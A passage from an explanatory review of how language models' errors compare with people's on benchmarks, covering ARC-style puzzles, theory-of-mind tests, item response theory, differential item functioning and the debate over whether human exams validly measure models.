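| People | 59.9% | 45% | | |

The classifiers could barely tell the errors of the two strongest configurations from people's, which makes those configurations look the most human. But stronger models make fewer errors, so the classifiers had much less to learn from. LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to accuracy alone. By contrast, when measured by the share of errors based on the wrong feature, GPT-OSS-120B was closest to people when run at low or medium effort, although the human figure comes from a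 larger set of puzzles than the models' figures.

People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between models it was 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four configurations are the same model with different amounts of effort. The models received the grids as rows of numbers, while people saw colored pictures. A symmetry that is obvious in a picture may be hard to find in a list of digits, so part of the difference may come from the format rather than from how people and models reason.

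A puzzle can have more than one reasonable answer. Among the errors with a matching program, 1.7% of the human ones and about 7% of Qwen3.5-27B's came from a rule that fits every example but gives a different final grid. Those answers are arguably as good as the official ones, but there are too few of them to explain much of the overlap in error types.

*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found a similar tendency to accept partial fits. When good models or the best human solver made a mistake, their answer usually fitted one or two of the clues but not the rest. The answer key was also incomplete. Two versions of GPT-5.6 each gave three valid answers that the key counted as wrong, and the best human solver gave one.

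### Questions about what people think and mean

Models can also fail on questions that people find easy. *CogToM* (2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. For each type of task, it compares the models' average accuracy with how often two experts gave the same answer. The two figures were close on most tasks, but on some, the experts agreed on every question and the models averaged below 30%. Ambiguous questions probably don't explain those failures, unless the experts happened to share an unusual reading.

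People and models can also find the same kinds of question hard to different degrees. In Li and colleagues' test with first-person videos, both did better on questions about goals than on questions about beliefs, but the models fell further behind people on beliefs. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They discarded any that GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 3.1 consistently answered correctly without the video, then tested the same two models on the rest, but they applied no similar filter for people.

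Taking a remark literally is a common mistake in conversation. *PILAPS* (2026) tests understanding of indirect speech, irony and other implied meanings in English and Chinese. In longer dialogues with irony, literal readings made up 54% of the models' errors and 45% of people's in one language, but 76% and 15% in the other. A model could therefore seem to make human-like errors in one language and very different ones in the other. However, the human figures are imprecise because the percentages are consistent with totals as small as 29 errors in the first language and 20 in the second.

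Models can also read too much into a remark. *DRInQ* (2026), another test of implied meaning, found that models often focused on one negative detail and chose a harsher interpretation than most people did. They also endorsed conclusions that were possible but went further than the conversation justified. These comparisons use the human consensus as the correct answer, so they can show where models differ from most people but not which mistakes models and people share.

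### Do stronger models become less like people?

Language models may fail on some of the same logic questions as people. People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several earlier studies in which language models showed the same bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found that they were, on average, about 11 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer. The bias was smaller in models that reasoned better (a correlation of −0.57). This is a rough estimate from only 14 models, but it makes sense, because a model that judges nearly every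 argument correctly can't be much more accurate on one kind than on the other.

High accuracy also limits how closely R1 and GPT-5.2 could match people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study. Suppose human accuracy is roughly normally distributed across items, and each model answer is scored only as right or wrong. A model that misses exactly the 10% of items that people find hardest, which is R1's error rate, can explain at most 34% of the variation in human accuracy. A model that misses the hardest 39%, which is Gemma 4 12B's error rate, can explain up to 62%. To check whether R1 fails where people fail, an evaluator could look at human accuracy on the items it missed, as Arthur did.

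Training weaker models to reason may make the questions they find difficult more similar to those people find difficult. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) asked people and small models to work out what deliberately obscure computer code does. For four models trained to reason, task difficulty correlated with difficulty for people at 0.30 to 0.47. For models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions, the correlation was close to zero. The most accurate model's correlation was 0.10 below the highest, but the study's reported p-values imply roughly 100 tasks, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

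The choice of people to compare the model with also matters. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models that accept images with people of different ability levels, many of them children. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models answered more like higher-ability participants, and the smallest models answered more like lower-ability participants, who were often younger. On vocabulary and visual pattern puzzles, the match depended more on the particular model. A strong model might therefore become less like the average person and more like the most able people. Studdiford and Lupyan's data could show whether R1 is closer to their best participants than to the group as a whole.

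Researchers can also compare how much effort a question takes people and models, even when a model makes almost no errors. This comparison doesn't depend on the gold labels. Arthur measured how long people took to answer each item and how much text each model wrote while reasoning about it. Adjusted for item length, the correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. The correlation was highest for GPT-OSS-120B, the least accurate of the eight models, and was 0.33 for R1. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, R1 also wrote more about the questions that people were more likely to get wrong. So some of the questions that are hard for people may also be hard for R1, even if it usually gets them right.

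People and models can both spend more effort on the same items without reasoning in the same way. An ambiguous item could slow down both, and some problems may demand more of anyone who tries to solve them. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that the same elements of reasoning predicted success in people and models, although the two reasoned in very different ways. The paper suggests that these elements may reflect what the problems require of any reasoner.

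## Do exam questions keep their order of difficulty when models take them?

Wrong gold labels are less of a worry with official exams than with everyday reasoning questions. Experts write and review exam questions, and test makers then try them on hundreds or thousands of people. These trials also show how hard each question is for people. An evaluator can therefore rank the questions by difficulty for people and for models, and compare the two orders.

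### Ability and difficulty

Test makers use a family of statistical models called *item response theory* to separate a test taker's ability from an item's difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to look for faulty benchmark items. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A test taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance on an item of difficulty 1.5.

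Now suppose that one item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 1.5 for models. A person with an ability of 1 will get it right 73% of the time, and a model with the same ability will get it right 38% of the time. An item that is harder for one group than for another at equal ability shows *differential item functioning* (DIF). Test makers look for DIF to catch biased questions, such as a mathematics problem whose wording confuses people still learning the language. A lower average score in one group doesn't by itself show DIF, because that group may have less of the ability.

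A test has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition from Meredith (1993):

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the true ability and g is the group. Among test takers with the same true ability y, knowing whether one is a person or a model shouldn't help anyone predict the answers.

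Under the Rasch model, items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, so the order can't differ between people and models if the same difficulties apply to both. But a matching order doesn't show that the difficulties are the same, because an item can be much harder for models without moving up the ranking.

A change in order doesn't prove DIF either, because real items differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. The three-parameter model allows for this:

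P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)),

where a is the item's discrimination and c is the chance that a very weak test taker guesses right. With a = 1 and c = 0, this is the Rasch model. Take one item with a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and ignore guessing. At ability 0, the chances of success are 50% on the first and 27% on the second. At ability 2, they are 73% and 95%. Strong and weak test takers disagree about which item is harder, although there is only one group. So if a strong model's order differs from the average student's, the evaluator should also check the order among the best students.

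### Putting people and models on one scale

A DIF analysis compares test takers of equal ability, so the evaluator has to measure people and AI models on the same scale. The answers alone don't establish a shared scale. In the Rasch model, an evaluator could add 1 to every AI model's ability and to every item's difficulty for AI models without changing any predictions. To link the two scales, evaluators choose *anchor items* and assume they are equally hard for both groups.

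The made-up exam below has two questions about a text and two about a graph. Humans and models have separate scales, each with the group's average ability set to 0.

| Question | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Text 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Graph 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Graph 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Two descriptions fit the answers equally well. If the evaluator uses the graph questions as anchors, models are as able as people on average, but the text questions are unusually easy for them. Using the text questions as anchors instead raises all the numbers for models by 1, so models are more able than people and the graph questions are unusually hard for them.

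It is often reasonable to assume that most items work the same way for two groups of people, but it is harder to say which items are safe anchors for comparing people with models. ETS's *How do we evaluate large language models* gives the example of a critical thinking test, whose designers might allow for differences in literacy but will probably assume that everyone can count and knows the cardinal directions. Language models are highly literate but may lack these basic skills.

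### How closely the two orders match

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues compared the order of difficulty for people and for models on four sets of questions. They gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and estimated each question's difficulty with a Rasch model, as if the models were a class of students. They then correlated the questions' difficulty ranking for models with their ranking for people.

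The correlation was 0.13 on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 0.39 on 1,385 questions from SAT Math, part of a US college admission test. It was about 0.3 on the SAT's reading and writing questions, and also on a set of English reading questions from Cambridge exams. So the order of difficulty changed a great deal on all four sets, and little of it remained on the medical exam.

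More than 90% of the models could answer 76% of the medical questions. Among the third that medical students found hardest, the figure was 70%, so a question's difficulty for students made little difference to the models. Difficulty for students mattered more on SAT Math, where the figure was 55% for all questions and 32% for the hardest third.

Hardly any questions were easy for people but hard for models, though the models' errors may have been in unexpected places. In each of the four sets, most models failed on at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people.

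The low correlation on the medical exam may partly be a ceiling effect. When every model answers every question, a question's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many models got it right. About three-quarters of the medical questions had at least 19 correct answers out of 21. If these were all tied and the rest were in exactly the human order, the correlation would still be about 0.75, so ties alone can't explain a figure of 0.13. Random slips are a bigger concern, because one or two could move a question from the top of this group to the bottom. An evaluator could check how much of the models' order is noise by splitting the models in half and correlating the question difficulties from the two halves.

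Some of the medical scores are also odd. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, got 71% of the medical questions right but only 23% of the SAT Math questions, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 89% on the medical exam, well above the 78% for OpenAI's much stronger o4-mini. Perhaps some models' training data included the medical questions. If so, the models' order of difficulty would partly depend on which questions they had memorized.

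Li and colleagues also showed each model the correct answers and asked it to rate how hard the questions were. The ratings' average correlations with human difficulty were 0.13 for the medical exam, 0.41 for SAT Math and about 0.3 for the two English sets, almost the same as the correlations based on the models' own errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors match human difficulty even less well than the ratings do, but this is true only for the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, whose correlations averaged 0.44. GPT-5's averaged 0.34, so a stronger model wasn't necessarily a better judge.

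The models' difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus," but models that agree about which questions look hard may still fail on different ones.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models resemble one another, because it examines their answers. The researchers gave 18 open models, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, 549 reading, history and economics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a testing program in US schools. The models also answered 504 of the Cambridge reading questions. For each question, the researchers averaged the probability a model gave to the right option over four orders of the options, then correlated this average with the share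 of students who answered correctly.

The models matched people best on the easiest level of the Cambridge questions, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other correlations were weaker, and they depended much more on the subject and grade than on the model. After adjusting the models' overall confidence to fit the students' answers, Säuberli and colleagues found that the models were all very similar to one another and very different from people.

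The models were especially bad at predicting which wrong options students choose. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that gave the right option the same probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models clearly beat it, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions. In one economics question, many students chose gross domestic product as the most common measure of inflation, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models, gave that option almost no probability.

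In some groups of fourth-grade history questions, models were more confident about the questions that students found harder. This result is uncertain because it comes from a set of 450 correlations, covering 25 groups of questions and 18 models, and about 22 of those would be statistically significant by chance alone. Because the models are similar, a chance result in one is also likely to appear in several others. The fourth-grade history groups contained only 15 to 37 questions each, and the models received text descriptions instead of any pictures.

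In both studies, the match was generally worse on questions that depend on remembering facts. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may be more comparable to people in reading comprehension than in recall from long-term memory. Students probably find a fact hard to remember if few courses cover it. A model has read far more than any student, so what it fails to recall should depend on other things.

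### Which questions change places

A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can pick out individual questions, whereas a correlation describes the exam as a whole. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared 931 high school students with six chatbots on 22 chemistry questions. The chatbots were an older and a newer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and each version took the test 20 times.

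Overall, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but they did well on different questions.

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16: following a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17: applying conservation of matter to a whole system | 48% | 98% |
| 6: interpreting representations of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15: relating gas volumes measured under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

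Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is −0.07. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.4. Still, knowing only which of these questions the students found hard would not have helped an evaluator much in predicting which ones the chatbots would miss.

To find questions with DIF, Zeinfeld and colleagues fitted the following equation to each one:

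log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G),

where R is the test taker's score on all the other questions, and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If β₂ is above zero and β₃ is zero, chatbots do better than students with the same score on the rest of the test. If β₃ isn't zero, the gap changes with ability. The method flagged four chemistry questions in the chatbots' favor and six in the students' favor. On a 40-question university entrance exam, it flagged six and four.

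Using R as the measure of ability avoids the need to choose anchor items, but it assumes that the other questions work about equally well for both groups. That assumption is doubtful here because the method flagged nearly half of the questions. If the test had contained more diagrams, the chatbots would probably have scored lower on the other questions, and their successes on questions 16 and 17 would have looked even more unusual.

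Zeinfeld and colleagues also tried an older technique, the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares people and chatbots within bands of similar scores. For every question that both methods flagged, the published results disagree about which group had the advantage. The Mantel–Haenszel results probably have their labels reversed, since they list question 6 as a chatbot advantage even though the chatbots scored 44 points lower than people on it. The researchers took the disagreement as one reason to check for false alarms.

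For that check, they reran the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. The regression method flagged nothing on the entrance exam, and on the chemistry test its false alarms were concentrated in a few questions that were poor measures of ability even among students. But 20 runs of one chatbot are more likely to repeat the same mistakes than 20 random students are, so the check can't show how many false alarms this repetition causes. A stricter version would choose six students and copy each one's answers 20 times.

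Two chemistry experts who examined the flagged questions thought that chatbots do well at applying formal rules but struggle with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts knew which group each question favored and didn't look at any unflagged questions for comparison, so their explanations still need testing. The chatbots also received the whole test as one PDF, so a chatbot that misread a page could lose points without misunderstanding any chemistry. Trouble reading a diagram counts as Messick's construct-irrelevant difficulty only if reading such diagrams isn't part of what the test should measure.

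### Are the models a population?

Test makers estimate an item's difficulty from a sample of the people who will take the test. For models, it isn't clear what population the sample should represent. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few original models.

The 21 models in Li and colleagues' study have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fourteen came from OpenAI or Alibaba's Qwen series, counting one that DeepSeek built on a Qwen model. Qwen3-32B appears twice, with and without its reasoning mode.

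Related models provide less information than their number suggests. If any two models' results on a question correlate at r because of their shared origins, n models are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated ones. With r at 0.3, 21 models are worth three, and even a thousand are worth only 3.3. An order of difficulty from such a sample may look precise and still change when the evaluator adds models from another developer.

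Questions can also have DIF between two models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer could raise a model's average noticeably by training it further on law. The law questions would then be easier for that model than for others that match it in every other subject. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to call the higher average an increase in "general intelligence".

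Researchers haven't settled whether to count a model as one test taker or many. In one analysis, Säuberli and colleagues treated a model's probabilities as the answers of a group of students. In another, they treated them as the chances that a single average student would answer correctly.

Li and colleagues found that models' scores hardly changed when they were asked to play weaker students, which an evaluator might try in order to create a more varied population. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT Math fell only from 92.4% to 91.4% when it was asked to play a weak student. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports a similar lack of low scores on a rating-scale questionnaire. In the part about PCs, people chose the lowest of four categories in 21.5% of their answers, and language models did so in 0.18%. For three of the items, no model-generated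 answer used that category, and the standard analysis with all four categories failed to reach a solution.

### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests to evaluate AI and to develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. A test score has meaning because test makers have checked, in a particular population, how the answers relate to the ability being tested, so even among people, nobody would use the SAT to assess young children.

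They don't claim to have proved that models lack human abilities or traits. Their argument is that measurement invariance is necessary for a valid comparison between groups, and that researchers compare people with models without testing for it. One way to test it is to assume that each answer depends on the trait as follows:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a constant, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate the values separately for people and models. If the λ values differ significantly, the items don't reflect the same trait equally well in both groups.

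Some of the clearest evidence for this position comes from personality questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) found that the answers of three language models didn't group into the same underlying traits as people's answers. A human-looking average score means little on such a questionnaire. Half of the statements may describe the opposite of the trait, so a model that agrees with all of them would get a middling score, as most people do. Exams have right answers, so a model can't get a high score by giving the same answer to every question. This makes the personality results weaker evidence about exams than the changes in the order of difficulty.

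People who use benchmarks to choose between models can reply that the scores only need to predict which model will do better on other tasks, and that this doesn't require invariance between models and people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* reports that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests were positively correlated and shared a general factor. A model's score on one test therefore helps predict its scores on the others, even if the factor has nothing to do with human intelligence.

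Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They cite Recht and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks and found that models kept their ranking even though their accuracies changed. But Sühr and colleagues argue that such rankings are stable only when the models have trained on the same data, which people and language models haven't. They also suggest that different benchmarks may have little in common except that they reflect how much computation was used in training.

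That last objection isn't very damaging for somebody choosing a model, because a score that mostly reflects training computation can still predict useful performance. The objection does matter if the person calls the score "reasoning" or decides what to trust the model with based on what a human with the same score could do.

Suppose that lawyers who score 80% on a bar exam make serious mistakes in 2% of their documents, models that score 80% make them in 10%, and models that score 90% make them in 5%. The exam scores rank the models correctly. But anyone who assumes that scores mean the same for models as for lawyers will expect the 90% models to make fewer serious mistakes than the lawyers, when they actually make more than twice as many. The only way to learn how often models make such mistakes is to check documents they have written.

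Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. Bar examiners have little reason to test whether candidates invent cases, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do so. The same exam score is much weaker evidence that a model won't invent them.

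## Does failing differently from people show that the benchmark measures something else?

On the medical licensing exam, knowing which questions students found hard was almost no help in predicting which ones models would miss. A critic could argue from such a result that the exam doesn't measure medical knowledge when a model takes it. Step by step, the argument would be:

1. The model and people miss different items.
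2. Test takers who solve items in the same way miss similar items.
3. So the model doesn't solve the items in the way people do.
4. A score measures the named ability only if the test taker solves the items in the way people do.
5. So the model's score doesn't measure the named ability.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are assumptions, and the other two follow from them.

### Do different errors mean a different method?

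In Step 1, an evaluator should try several prompts before deciding which items the model misses, because the choice of prompt can distort a comparison of errors, as can faulty labels, small samples and gaps in accuracy. Lin cites studies in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or a new order of examples, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A model may therefore miss many items under one prompt that it would get right under another.

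Step 2 is the position of Geirhos and colleagues, who consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. The critic uses the "necessary" part to infer different strategies from different errors. That inference holds only if the errors come from the strategy. Two students who use the same method for long multiplication will miss different problems if one believes that 7 × 8 is 54 and the other forgets to carry when tired. Two students with the same habits will also miss different problems if one has a badly printed copy of the test.

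People can also make the same errors for reasons unrelated to strategy. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people may make more mistakes toward the end of an experiment, and they recommend showing each person the items in a different random order. If everyone sees the same order, they may be tired when they reach the same items. Their errors will then overlap more, and a model that doesn't tire will look less like them than it should.

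Different errors are therefore good evidence for step 3 only if the model and people received the same input and people's errors overlap much more with one another's than with the model's. Even then, the errors are evidence about the method, and any conclusion about the named ability depends on step 4.

### Names that promise a process and names that promise a result

Step 4 is close to true for names that describe how the test taker gets the answer, such as "models human inference" or "humanlike abstraction", but mostly false for names that describe only what the test taker can do, such as "solves algebra problems".

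A pocket calculator adds in binary and never fails to carry. Its rare errors, such as rounding the last digit of a long decimal, aren't errors children make. Nobody concludes from them that the calculator can't add. But if somebody presented it as a model of how children add, those errors would be strong evidence against the claim.

In Lin's review, the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model only as a tool, for example to classify text, mainly has to check that it is accurate, that its answers hold up when the prompt changes and that its probabilities are calibrated. Someone who claims that the model simulates people also has to show that it reproduces the spread of human answers or the effects found in human experiments. The strongest claim, that a model explains human thinking, requires evidence that its internal processes are informative about human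 ones. Errors that differ from people's count directly against the last two claims, but they are compatible with the first as long as there aren't too many of them.

Testing theory doesn't settle step 4. Lin cites a definition by Borsboom and colleagues (2004), under which a measure is valid if the test taker has the attribute and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. That definition doesn't require the test taker to use a human method. But the professional standards for educational testing call for evidence about *response processes*, which shows whether test takers reach their answers in the way the interpretation of the score assumes. An interpretation that assumes nothing about the method needs much less of this evidence.

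Errors still matter when a benchmark is named for a result, because the name covers more than the items on the test. Suppose an algebra benchmark has 100 equations, 90 of which have whole-number solutions. A model that tries whole numbers until one fits misses the other ten and scores 90%. A student who rearranges the equations but slips on one in ten also scores 90%. On new equations, half of which have fractional solutions, the model scores 50% and the student still scores 90%.

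The original errors already showed this, because the model missed all ten equations with fractional solutions while the student's misses were scattered. The problem is which equations the model missed, not that its errors differ from the student's. A second model might miss ten equations that write their numbers as words but still solve any equation written in the usual way. Its errors would also differ from the student's, but the name fits the second model much better because fractions are part of algebra and spelled-out numbers arguably aren't.

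Many benchmark names could be either kind. "Commonsense reasoning" might mean reasoning as people do or just reaching the conclusions that sensible people reach. François Chollet, who created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), wrote in 2019 that it could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence," so under his description the process matters too, although the benchmark's name sounds like a name for a result.

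### Failing for reasons outside the ability

People can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability *competence* and what someone does on a particular occasion *performance*. Firestone (2020) argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. Similarly, a language model without assistant training may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions may show that it has the ability.

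Test conditions often differ as well. People tend to get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, as ChaosNLI's workers did, while models often get the question with no preparation.

This objection is easy to overuse, because almost any failure could have some outside cause. It is convincing only if the person raising it identifies the cause and predicts what will happen when an evaluator removes it. In *The Shared Word*, the study of Dutch word puzzles, some models ran out of space before they gave an answer. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these models were mostly looping through the same answers and no longer making progress. A higher limit would fix a failure of performance, but it probably wouldn't have helped here.

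The objection also has a limit. If a model misses items because of their format, it may well have the named ability, but its score is still a poor measure of that ability. Step 5 is therefore still true, though not for the reason the critic gave, and the remedy is to change the format rather than rename the benchmark.

### Is it a bias to expect human errors?

Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that researchers have worried a lot about seeing human qualities in models that lack them, but too little about the opposite mistake. They describe two forms of this mistake. *Auxiliary oversight* means ignoring outside factors that limit a model's performance, as in the examples above. *Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a model's ability because its method differs from a human's.

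When a benchmark is named for a result, step 4 is a clear case of mechanistic chauvinism. It would be absurd to require a model to make carrying errors before saying it can add. People's errors are often faults nobody wants in a model, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true. On the everyday questions from Studdiford and Lupyan, R1 and GPT-5.2 beat people and matched their answers less closely than weaker models did. Some of that mismatch comes from the models answering correctly where people were wrong.

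Being better than people doesn't explain every mismatch, though. *CogGym* (2026), which draws on experiments from 100 papers, found no signs that models with superhuman performance are less like people. Some of its questions have no answer key, so a model can't differ from people on them by being more correct, and the charge of bias is weaker there.

In *CogGym*, the answers of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro explained nearly all the variation in human answers (measured by R²) in some experiments and hardly any in others, even within one topic, such as theory of mind or physical reasoning. Results varied widely even among experiments from the same paper. An evaluator who knows only that a test is about "theory of mind" therefore can't reliably predict whether a model will answer it as people do.

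Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question the assumption that benchmarks made for people are the right way to evaluate models. Sühr and colleagues reached a similar position because nobody had checked that the tests work the same way for people and models.

Human answers still have some uses despite the charge of bias. If nearly everyone gets an item right, its gold label is probably correct and its wording is probably clear, so an evaluator can set aside two of the most common excuses for a model's miss. For example, the model that tries whole numbers solves 3x + 7 = 52, where x is 15, but fails on 2x = 1, which most students would find trivial. The failure shows that the model has no general method for solving equations, because any such method, human or not, would work on 2x = 1.

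However, tasks that people find trivial can still be complex. People see a cup on a table without effort, but seeing it requires an enormous amount of computation. A model's failure on an easy picture may therefore show only that it lacks an ability that people hardly notice they are using.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A shortcut can also produce right answers, and then comparing errors won't reveal it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by asking models to state their rules for solving ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1. Moskvichev and colleagues built the set in 2023 to test 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

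Three models from 2025 received the puzzles either as images or as text that gave each color as a number. For every puzzle, the model had to give the final grid and describe the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way or didn't fit the examples. They did the same with rules that people had written in Moskvichev and colleagues' study.

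In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. OpenAI's o3 stated that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the color numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colors could change the answer Claude's rule gives, even though the puzzle would be the same for a person.

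The models in this table could also write and run Python code. People saw the puzzles only as images.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, text | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | |
| Right answers, images | 29.2% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 73% |
| Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule | about 27% (text) | about 27% (text) | about 19% (text) | about 7% (images) |
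| Intended rule stated, images | 40.0% | 23.5% | 14.4% | |

On the text puzzles, o3 scored slightly higher than people. If only right answers with an intended rule counted, o3 would score about 55% and people between 54% and 68%. The human range is wide because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers, some of which were missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended, people would be no better than o3. This is unlikely, but the gap is less certain than the figures of 27% and 7% suggest.

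The comparison also confounds the solver with the format, because the models were given numbers and people were given pictures. A person who sees only colors can't sort them by their number codes. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from the numbers, which nobody has tested. They reply that researchers had taken high scores on the numbered version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the rules show that this inference isn't safe. That is a good reply to a claim about how models solve the puzzles. If the claim is only that a model can solve them, an unintended rule matters when it fails on new grids, and renumbering the colors would test this directly. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models do depend on the standard color numbers in ARC-AGI-1 and its successor.

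A stated rule may not be the one the model used. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid followed from the rule, but a model could have found its answer some other way and then written a rule to describe it. The rules also varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 text puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of them. The overall shares hardly changed, so the 27% describes o3's rules in general fairly well, but it doesn't show how o3 solves any particular puzzle.

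With images, the pattern reversed, and all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For example, they often got the size of the grid wrong. The distinction between competence and performance matters here because many of the errors came from reading the picture or filling in the grid, not from missing the concept. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the image puzzles right, and judged by that score alone, it would seem to understand almost none of the concepts.

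A rule that works by accident should fail on some new grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and as many grids for each puzzle as a researcher wants. They tested newer open models on 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average, solving 63.5% of grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

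If a model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so the successes are concentrated in certain puzzles. The best models seem to have a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a method that works on only some of the grids. That method could be a shortcut, or it could be the right rule with frequent mistakes in writing out large grids. Examining the wrong grids, as LeGris and colleagues did when they looked for programs that reproduced each error, would help distinguish the two.

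Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped the puzzles mainly by the operation they required, such as recoloring or moving an object, and not by concepts like "inside and outside". A person who had to choose one of the 16 concepts for each puzzle picked the intended one 96.75% of the time. The concept names therefore fit the puzzles as a person reads them, but a model's score under "inside and outside" may depend a good deal on whether it can carry out the operation. This evidence is only suggestive because, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* warns, a feature found inside a model may contribute little to what the model does.

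### An exam made of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Reviewers accepted a starting question only if it was simple to explain, people could answer it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd.

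The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every version of a question correctly in repeated attempts, they passed an average of 85.8% of the sets of versions. All five reached 100% on a looser measure that gives credit for succeeding within four attempts, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

If the errors were random, the figure would be much lower than 85.8%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each of four attempts at each of four versions would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some families, and what those families have in common is worth examining.

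Many people might not meet this standard of consistency either. ChaosNLI's workers missed about 8% of their easy checks, and someone with that error rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 26% of the time. The checks were quick judgments about sentences, so this doesn't predict how people would do on the exam, but 85.8% isn't obviously worse than human. Kelly and colleagues defend the standard on the practical ground that an automated process can't depend on a model that sometimes fails at a basic step. That concern is about results, and it would be just as serious if people failed in the same places.

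The exam can't show how much models' errors differ from people's in general, because its questions were selected for that difference. At least one of five models had to get each starting question wrong at least once in four attempts, and the question also had to look easy for people. A benchmark of questions that are easy for models but that people get wrong would make people look just as strange.

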